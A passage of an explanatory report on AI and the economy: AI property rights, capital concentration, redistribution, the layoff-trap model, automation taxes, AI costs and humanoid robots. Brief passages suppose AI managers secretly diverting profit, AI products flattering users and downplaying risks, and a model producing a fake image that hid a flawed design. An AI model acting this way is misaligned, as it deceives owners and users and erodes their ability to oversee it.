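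Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Under a bill before the Ohio Legislature, AI systems could not own or control property, and their assets would count as belonging to whoever was responsible for developing or operating them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny that AI is conscious, ban legal personhood for it, or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises these laws as premature. An AI system could also get around a ban by acting through a person who holds the bank account.

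Some writers want AI systems to have property rights in order to protect people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, people and AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best choice is to disable or destroy the other. Salib and Goldstein think the risk of conflict would fall if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can.

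Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with property would have a reason to protect everyone's property. He uses the example of Alaska, whose private and state wealth is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because every owner would then fear being next, and the economy would suffer. AI systems that robbed people would give one another the same fear. He accepts that this would not restrain a single AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else, or a group of AI systems that could coordinate perfectly.

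Mowshowitz disagrees in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel. He expects AI systems with property rights to end up owning all the capital even if they respect human property, because they would be the best investors. He also thinks they might agree to take what people had left while respecting one another's property, since societies have often done this to wealthy groups that lacked power. Even if Assadi's argument is correct, people would keep what they own but could still lose their share of the economy. In the saving example, people lose half the economy even though everyone's property rights are secure.

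### Ownership by a few people

Laws that keep AI systems from owning property would still leave most people with very little property. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

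Poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. If all income came from capital and everybody had the same saving rate, tax rate and return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, inequality could keep rising above 0.95.

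Today's rich might not keep their position either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares them, as Duvenaud does, to the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, who fell behind because factories earned more than land and industrialists could expand them much further. If landowners started with 95% of wealth and it grew by 3% a year, while industrialists' wealth grew by 15%, the industrialists would overtake them in about 27 years. Owners of today's land and companies could fall behind in the same way if advanced AI creates new kinds of capital.

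Davidson expects people to avoid this by having AI invest for them. But that helps only if the investments are open to them. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and mostly large investors can buy into such firms. Small investors do own part of some private firms indirectly, because listed companies such as Microsoft hold stakes in firms such as OpenAI.

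Davidson agrees that economic power would probably become highly concentrated, but argues that the owners would still be human. Whether the owners are human may make little difference to the income of people who own nothing. Growiec and colleagues observe that when profits leave a country, its people are no better off if the money goes to foreigners than if it goes to autonomous AI. It matters more for what people can do about the concentration, because governments can tax human owners.

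### Sharing income and ownership

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to keep taxes on earnings low to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. If output grew 100-fold, a tax of 1% of output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today.

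Growiec and colleagues compared policies using a model in which output needs both physical capital (including computers and robots) and thinking, done by people or AI. In the model, people keep a stable share of income as long as some essential thinking still needs them. Once AI can do all of it, firms can copy the software onto every available machine. Machines then become the scarce input, and their owners' share of income tends to 100%. After that, only policies that draw on the owners' income keep working.

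For example, suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 55, owners of physical capital 35 and owners of AI software 10. A 50% tax on software income raises 5% of output, and a 20% tax on capital income raises 7%. Later the economy produces 1,000, of which workers receive 20, owners of physical capital 950 and owners of AI software 30. At the same rates, the software tax now raises 1.5% of output, and the capital tax raises 19%.

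Revenue from the software tax fades because competition is expected to make software cheap as it becomes plentiful. But a few companies dominate the market for the most advanced AI, and Growiec and colleagues do not model how those companies set prices. If they could keep prices high, a software tax would raise money for longer.

The table combines their results with the practical limits that they, and Trammell and Patel, describe. Every policy except shared ownership pays out its revenue equally as a basic income.

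| Policy | Does it reduce inequality once AI can do all work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use, charged per unit of text or data processed | No | Software's share of income shrinks |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat | Misses profits that owners reinvest |
| Tax on land and energy | Somewhat | Natural resources earn under 5% of income |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Yes | Owners can invest abroad instead |
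| Permits to build computers and robots | Yes | Countries must agree on limits |
| Shared ownership (universal basic capital) | Yes | Ownership concentrates again if people can sell |

Under universal basic capital, everyone receives a share in the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues favour it because payments grow automatically with the capital stock, while a government has to keep raising a basic income as the economy grows. Universal basic capital also spreads ownership, whereas a capital tax leaves the machines with a few owners, who would have reasons to hide their wealth or lobby for smaller payments. Trammell and Patel also argue that power, as well as income, stays widely shared only if capital is redistributed. But shares that people cannot sell would give them influence over firms only if the shares carried votes.

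Capital taxes are hard to enforce in one country, and faster growth would make this harder. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money in the other country, it takes about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the first when returns are 5% a year, and no more than a year when returns are 100%. Factories that need no workers could also move almost anywhere. The country that attracted the most capital might then grow so large that others could not punish it for refusing to cooperate. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor and enforce agreements, but call this hope tenuous.

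Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which countries would agree to cap the production of computers and robots and auction tradable permits to build them. Each state would pay the revenue to its citizens as a dividend. Because firms would pay in advance, the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits. The cap would also let governments limit the machine economy directly, which a tax on profits does not do.

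### Owners who cannot follow the decisions

Even owners who receive all the profits may have only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, if they cannot follow what their AI managers do. Davidson replies that owners could ask other AI systems for truthful advice. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI that does what people want could increase their effective control, because the AI would be more competent than they are. Shareholders already collect dividends from companies whose daily decisions they do not follow.

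Shareholders can do this because they can compare companies. Suppose an AI manager earns 10% a year but diverts a tenth of the profit to its own purposes, and the owner reinvests the rest. After 50 years the owner has 74 times the original capital instead of 117 times. If other managers report 10%, the owner can notice the difference and switch. If every available manager diverts the same amount, the owner can't detect the loss by comparing them.

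Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, but someone who lives on dividends or a basic income has no other income if those payments stop. Trammell and Patel admit that people may lose influence over the state when production stops needing them. They suggest that people could still have power through their ability to cause destruction, which AI may give to many more people, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. They want a system in which people have enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. Governments would have strong reasons to take such power away, so it looks like a weak substitute for workers' ability to strike.

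Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 companies lead in AI and hundreds of other firms sell products based on their models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they flatter users and play down long-term risks because such products sell better. People come to accept AI spending resources on aims of its own. Those who insist on truthful AI keep some of their wealth, but they are a shrinking minority, partly because they use AI less and start fewer AI companies.

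He found this story more convincing than he had expected. But he still guessed that, if developers learn to make AI do what people want, a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

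## How strongly profit pushes firms to automate

The faster firms automate, the less time governments have to decide who should own the machines or share the income from them. Rising wages and falling machine prices should both speed up automation, and the evidence for the effect of wages is strong. AI is becoming cheaper and more capable very quickly, but most firms have not yet seen this in their profits.

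### Dearer and scarcer labour

Higher wages lead companies to invent labour-saving machines as well as to buy them. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025) identified which patents held by machinery developers were for automation. They estimated the wages that each developer's customers pay by combining data on 41 countries with the developer's exposure to each market. This let them compare developers whose customers faced rising pay for low-skilled workers with developers whose customers did not.

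Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues found that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents. Patents for other machinery did not respond, so a general rise in demand for new machinery is unlikely to explain the result. Cheaper labour had the opposite effect. Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s pushed unemployed people to take jobs and helped to hold down low pay. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers found that the reforms reduced automation patents at foreign companies more exposed to the German market.

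These results concern machinery and low-skilled work. According to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, the researchers want further study of whether rising pay for highly skilled people encourages AI development in the same way.

A shortage of workers can have a similar effect. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose populations were ageing faster installed more industrial robots, because they had fewer middle-aged workers to do manual factory jobs. Ageing accounted for more than a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Ageing countries might also differ in other ways, so the two economists predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which could not have been a response to robots.

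The supply of workers to American farms fell suddenly in 1964, when the US government ended the bracero programme, under which Mexican men did seasonal farm work. This excluded almost half a million workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states that had relied on these workers to different degrees and could find no effect on the wages or employment of American farm workers. Farmers instead adopted methods that needed less labour, such as mechanical tomato harvesters, and changed which crops they grew. A shortage of labour therefore speeds up automation most where a suitable machine already exists.

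### Cheaper and more capable AI

The cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching the same score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

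The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by about 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up. A firm that waits a year may therefore pay far less for the same ability, which gives it a reason to delay as well as to automate.

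Other estimates of the yearly fall in price vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which it ranges from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Prices may also understate what AI costs to provide. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies run large losses, so investors may be covering part of the cost.

Cheaper AI helps firms only if it can do work they would otherwise pay for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures this using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which AI does at least as well. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete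 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

The projects were worth about 144,000 dollars in total, or 600 dollars each on average. People took a median of 11.5 hours to complete one, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In the July test, the highest-scoring model could spend up to 150 dollars on each project.

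Suppose a firm tries AI first on a 600-dollar project and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. Each success saves 600 dollars, so an attempt that costs 150 dollars pays for itself if AI succeeds more than 25% of the time. A person also has to check the work. The Decoder reported that AI judges scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high, and that the model had produced a fake, attractive image of a building while its 3D design was flawed. The table adds 50 dollars for this check and shows what would happen if the price of AI fell 13-fold.

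| Cost of the AI attempt | Cost of a person's check | Success rate at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 150 dollars | none | 25% |
| 150 dollars | 50 dollars | 33% |
| 12 dollars | 50 dollars | 10% |
| 12 dollars | none | 2% |

If every attempt had used its full budget, AI would not have saved money at July's success rate, but it would have at November's, with the same cost per attempt. After a 13-fold fall in the price of AI, human checking would make up about four-fifths of the remaining cost, so further price cuts would save little. These figures assume AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which is probably too generous.

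Work inside an organisation can be harder to automate than a freelance project. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average. In a later test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Hong and colleagues think ordinary tests overstate AI's usefulness because the tests favour work that is easy to grade and companies sometimes train models to do well on them.

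### Why profits have not followed

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. One possible reason is that firms have to reorganise work before they can save money. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant pays for the software at once, but it saves on wages only if it can combine jobs, hire fewer people or take on more work with the same staff. If the parts of a job depend on one another, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, profits could stay flat for years and then rise quickly.

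Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimated in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of 35 did. He thought it was harder to say what the council should do in future and whether AI should replace people there. He was also concerned about young economists, who learn by doing the work that AI would take over. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves their wages immediately but may run short of experienced people years later, so its early profits would overstate the benefit.

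Companies' statements about layoffs are weak evidence of how much they have automated. In 2025, US employers announced more than a million job cuts and cited AI for about 55,000, or roughly 5%, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. A November 2026 revision of their paper reported that AI had become the most-cited reason, cited for about a fifth of the cuts announced in the first nine months of the year. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

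Executives may prefer to blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales or past over-hiring. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics found that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", according to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed*. The firm suspected some were using AI to cover up shortcomings. The increase from 5% to a fifth could reflect more automation, more companies using AI as an excuse, or both.

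### Why competing firms may automate too much

Competition is another reason automation may not raise profits. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms can automate so much that they make less money than if they had all held back. Over-automation, as they call it, happens because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the money it saves, but the workers' lost spending reduces sales at competing firms too.

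The model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Each automated task saves a firm *s* and costs the whole industry *ℓ* in lost sales. If a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, *s* is 0.7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, they lose 0.7 of income per automated task. If workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses half of that amount in sales, so *ℓ* is 0.35.

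Leaving lost sales aside, a firm would automate *s*/*k* of its tasks, where *k* again measures how quickly integration gets harder and is 1 in this example. The firm also counts its own share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*, but not the rest, so it automates this share of its tasks:

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

If the firms could choose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of the lost sales:

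*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

The best automation rate for the firms as a group is 35%, however many there are. The table shows the rates they choose when they compete. Profit and income are measured against each firm's original wage bill, set at 100, and workers' income includes the income that displaced workers recover.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income |
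|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 66.5% | +1.2 | 53.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

When there are very many firms, automation cuts workers' income by almost half and adds nothing to profits. Flat profits therefore do not prove that firms are automating little. But automation can explain flat profits in this way only if firms have replaced many workers, and the two economists accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect.

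Firms over-automate in this model even when they can see what will happen. Suppose two firms face no integration costs and use AI that saves only 0.3 per task, less than the 0.35 in lost sales. If neither automates, their profits stay the same. If both do, each loses 5 for every 100 of its wage bill. If only one automates, it gains 12.5 and the other loses 17.5. Both therefore automate and both lose, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Davidson thinks world leaders could escape a similar dilemma, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could, because they cannot easily observe one another's automation or reverse their own.

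Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition in modern economic terms. Marx thought competition forced firms to act in ways that were rational for each of them but damaged the system they all depended on. The model supports part of the argument by Kulveit and his co-authors, because it shows how ordinary business decisions can lead to an outcome that nobody wants. But in the model, people still make all the decisions, and a government can change the result.

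### So-so automation

The example in which AI saves only 0.3 per task is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation. With integration costs included again, the firms together would do best to automate nothing, because automating each task would lose them more in sales than it saves. Ten competing firms would still automate 26.5% of their tasks, and their profits would fall by 4.8 for every 100 of their original wage bill. With the better AI in the table, the same firms gained 1.2.

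Better AI does not remove the excess automation, however. With good AI, firms automate 66.5% instead of 35%, an excess of 31.5 percentage points. The excess is similar with so-so AI, where firms automate 26.5% instead of zero. Good AI makes more automation worthwhile, but it also leads firms to automate more.

Acemoglu and Restrepo give a different reason to expect too much so-so automation. They think the technology industry may be biased towards building tools that replace workers, even where tools that help workers would add more to output. This bias would affect even a firm with no competitors. In the layoff model, by contrast, a single firm chooses the best rate of automation because it bears all the lost sales itself.

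### Why the remedy is a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table applies their formulas to ten firms in the example with good AI.

| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Best share for firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
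| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Nine of the ten firms agree to cooperate | 38.5% for those nine | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of lost pay | 68% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A tax on profits takes the same share of a firm's profit whatever it does, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much it automates. It could even make the problem worse if higher profits attracted new firms, since each firm would then bear a smaller part of the lost sales. Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the industry, but most of the benefit goes to competitors, so no firm would do it voluntarily.

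An agreement among nearly all the firms would bring automation close to the best rate, but each member could make more by breaking it. Helping displaced workers recover more of their pay leads firms to automate slightly more, but it also reduces the harm from each layoff, so the rate that is best for everyone rises too. The gap between that rate and the one firms choose falls from 31.5 to 18 percentage points.

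The tax on automation charges each firm for the sales its competitors lose when it automates, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With ten firms, this is 0.315 for a task on which a worker would earn 1, or about 14,000 a year for replacing a worker who earns 45,000. Governments could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost sales and therefore the tax needed later. They would need to know how much each firm automates, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think governments could estimate from payroll records and audits of what firms buy.

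The tax helps workers more reliably than it helps owners. In the example, holding back on automation raises each firm's profit before tax to 6.1 above its starting level, but the firm pays about 11 in tax, which leaves it 4.9 below that level unless the government returns the money. If the government pays the money equally to all workers, who spend half of it in the industry, the firm ends up 0.6 above its starting level, compared with 1.2 without the tax. Owners therefore have reason to oppose the tax unless they receive a good part of the revenue.

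In the June 2026 version of their paper, the two economists concluded that a tax on automation was the only policy they studied that fully corrects the problem. In the summary of their November revision, they claim only that other remedies "need not eliminate" the excess. The difference matters most for policies that help displaced workers, because if those workers recovered all of their lost pay, no sales would be lost and no tax would be necessary.

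### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, but displaced workers looking for jobs would push wages down. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, AI would save only 0.5 per task, and ten firms would automate about 47% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. The best rate at that wage would be 22%, so the gap between the two rates would narrow from 31.5 to about 25 percentage points. The gap closes only when wages fall to the cost of AI, which would leave workers almost as poor as automation would have.

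The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. But Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that people who become rich from AI will spend their money and create new service industries. If owners in the example spent half of their profits on the industry's products, ten firms would still automate 63.6% of tasks. Their spending would help much more if it created well-paid work elsewhere for displaced workers. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly these workers find new jobs and how much those jobs pay.

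Past research has found large and lasting pay losses after layoffs, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers recover only part of their lost pay. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, since each would receive only part of the benefit from workers' extra spending. The two economists mention that jobs building data centres and energy supplies might pay more, but they see little evidence of this so far.

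The newsletter Forward Future argues that the model understates what a basic income could do. People with a secure income could afford to retrain, start a business or hold out for a better job, so they might recover more of their lost pay. In the model, a basic income would then be a partial remedy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their result covers only a basic income that does not affect how people find work. The criticism is fair, but experiments are needed to find out whether the payment would raise or lower re-employment, since some people might use it to work less.

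Brian Albrecht, replying in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* to a similar scenario of layoffs and shrinking demand, argued that falling prices would naturally limit the decline, because people buy more when goods become cheaper. Prices do fall in the layoff model, but total spending depends only on people's incomes, so lower prices let customers buy more without increasing firms' total revenue.

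When AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its competitors. These gains cancel out when every firm does the same, so the excess automation grows. But the extra output makes goods cheaper, which benefits customers. The two economists acknowledge that their measure of losses leaves this out, because it counts money and not goods. Over-automation could therefore reduce profits while making people who still had an income better off.

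The effect on the rest of the economy is harder to determine. The pay that workers lose goes to owners, who save more of it than workers would. In theory, interest rates would then fall until other people borrowed and spent the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this adjustment stalls when interest rates are already near zero, or when workers lose income permanently and cannot borrow to make up for it. Interest rates were well above zero in 2026, so only their second reason applied. They also see an early sign of weak demand in the first quarter of 2026, when business investment contributed more than consumer spending to US growth. But this could also mean that owners' savings were being put to use, since building data centres employs people too.

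*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) gives another argument for taxing automation. In its model, workers are slow to move to new jobs and can borrow little while they do. Firms are willing to wait for the gains from automation, but displaced workers need money straight away. Slowing automation raises total consumption in the early years, when those workers value it most. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government would tax automation for this reason even if it did not care about equality. Their argument applies to a firm without competitors, so it would still hold if Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas were wrong about lost sales.

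A country that taxed automation when others did not could drive it abroad, as with taxes on capital. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or import charges, like those some governments use to support carbon taxes.

The main test of the layoff model will be whether profits fall in industries where many competing firms lay off workers. Ordinary economics predicts that a cost-cutting technology should at first raise the profits of firms that adopt it. The two economists suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Many firms in these industries are adopting AI at the same time, and banks have to report enough about their business for researchers to compare automation with revenue.

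## What robots can do in factories, homes and repair work

Software can answer customers' calls and check invoices, but machines that replaced people throughout production would also have to load parts, clean rooms, lay cables and repair whatever breaks. Restrepo's model assumes that machines will eventually be able to do this physical work, and Critch's chain of automated mines, factories and power stations depends on it. By late 2026, robots did a great deal of physical work in places that engineers had arranged for them, but very little elsewhere.

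### Why physical work resists automation

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor. A conveyor or a person brings each part to the same spot, so the arm can repeat one movement all day without having to find the part. In a kitchen or a repair job, the objects and their positions differ every time.

According to *π0.5* (2025), an article by the robot software company Physical Intelligence, robots can already dance and perform acrobatics, but the biggest challenge is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. *Андроиды выходят на смену*, a survey of robots at work in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, repeats a Reuters example of a robot that learned an operation at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, the layout of the parts and the lighting differed slightly.

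Robots need examples to learn from, and these are scarce. Training a general model for controlling robots typically takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record about 7 million hours in a year. Language models didn't face this shortage because people had already put huge amounts of text online.

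Battery life and wear also limit mobile robots. Most humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape and work in places built for people, run for two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate that Vedomosti cites. A robot working 20 hours a day would have to recharge or change its battery five to ten times. Its motors, gearboxes, joints and sensors wear down too, and they don't heal as a cut finger does.

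Mistakes also do more harm than in office work. An employee can delete a bad paragraph before anyone reads it, but a dropped part may stop a production line, and a falling robot may injure someone. Falls become much more dangerous as robots get bigger. A robot with the same proportions but twice the height has about eight times the mass, so its motors need roughly eight times the energy to keep it upright. If it falls, that energy can go into its moving legs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Robots could work behind barriers, but they would then lose part of the advantage of fitting into places built for people.

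### The argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that the companies spending most on humanoids were training them on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots manual skills mainly from videos of people at work, which Brooks thinks leave out most of what hands do.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

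Brooks argues that learning from large amounts of data worked so well for speech, images and text because people had already spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures, and far longer writing language down. Engineers knew which parts of the signal mattered before they trained any model. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back. Robot hands are also poor, and most still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

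Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

One of Brooks's readers replied that a robot need not sense the world as people do. It could learn the same task from different signals, combining infrared, ultrasonic and motion sensors with crude touch. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion between Cotra and Lee, compared this to self-driving cars, which use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras. Brooks answered his reader that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras. The two positions are therefore closer than the title of his essay suggests, but they differ on how long it would take to build the sensors and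 collect the data.

Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and could not do many factory or nursing jobs at the usual speed. People without touch cannot reach into a bag without looking and pick out the right object from several.

Figure has since moved towards Brooks's position. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control system that uses fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras, both new in the Figure 03 robot. This doesn't settle how much touch data a robot needs. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, suspects that robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, doubts that their hands are good enough. But he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit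 them, for example with bigger knobs.

Something similar has already happened in warehouses. According to Brooks, soft shipping packages and robots' suction cups developed together until suction became the fastest way to pick the packages up.

### How many robots are at work

The world had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects annual installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

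Factories worldwide have only one industrial robot for every 66 employees. South Korea leads with about one for every nine (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

Humanoids add only a little to these numbers, and estimates of how much vary. The table compares three research firms' estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. The last column gives the total without the two largest makers, both Chinese.

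| Research firm | All humanoids | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |

The figures come from Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). IDC's total is higher because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other firms do, although it counts the fewest from Unitree. The firms may define a humanoid differently or have found different makers. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments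 Surge in China* (2026), but the alliance promotes the industry and so has a reason to report a high number.

The totals for 2025 differ even more, with IDC counting about 18,500 humanoids and the IFR about 7,000. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the IFR left out consumer and military models and counted only robots that operate autonomously. The lower number is therefore the better guide to how many robots businesses could put to work. The IFR's secretary general said many of these still did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to collect training data.

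According to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), IDC estimates that about 30% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. On IDC's totals, about 7,500 humanoids went into real-world work in that half-year, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. Factories were installing industrial robots more than 40 times as fast.

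Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, put the industrial and commercial share at over 70%, most likely because "commercial" covers robots that greet shoppers or perform on stage. Entertainment and commercial performance took the largest share of shipments in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026). IDC's 30% is the safer estimate, though even that probably includes trials.

The American makers Apptronik, Figure and Agility each delivered only tens of humanoids in 2025, IT Brief UK reported, citing IDC data. Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line in late 2026. Elon Musk told investors that it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

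Forecasts for shipments of humanoid robots in 2030 range from 500,000 to 1.2 million. To reach IDC's figure of 750,000, shipments would have to more than double every year from 2025. The research firm Gartner is more cautious about factories and warehouses, where it expects fewer than 20 companies to move humanoids beyond trials into normal production by 2028.

### Trials in factories and warehouses

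The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to BMW's account in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and helped to make over 30,000 cars. Over the ten months that BMW gives for the trial, it worked an average of about 29 hours a week, well short of round-the-clock work. BMW also adapted the plant for the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

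In June 2026 its successor, Figure 03, arrived at the same plant to do harder work. It takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them on trolleys in the right order. The investor research site Sacra puts the number of these robots at 40, though it is a less authoritative source than BMW.

GXO, a logistics company, began testing Agility's Digit robot in 2023 at a warehouse in Georgia, where Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers. At 60 an hour, the rate another humanoid reached in a trial at a Siemens factory, one robot would need about 42 weeks of 40 hours to move that many. GXO has also signed an agreement with Apptronik for up to 1,000 of its Apollo robots over four years (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The number depends on whether the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets in trials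 that start in 2027.

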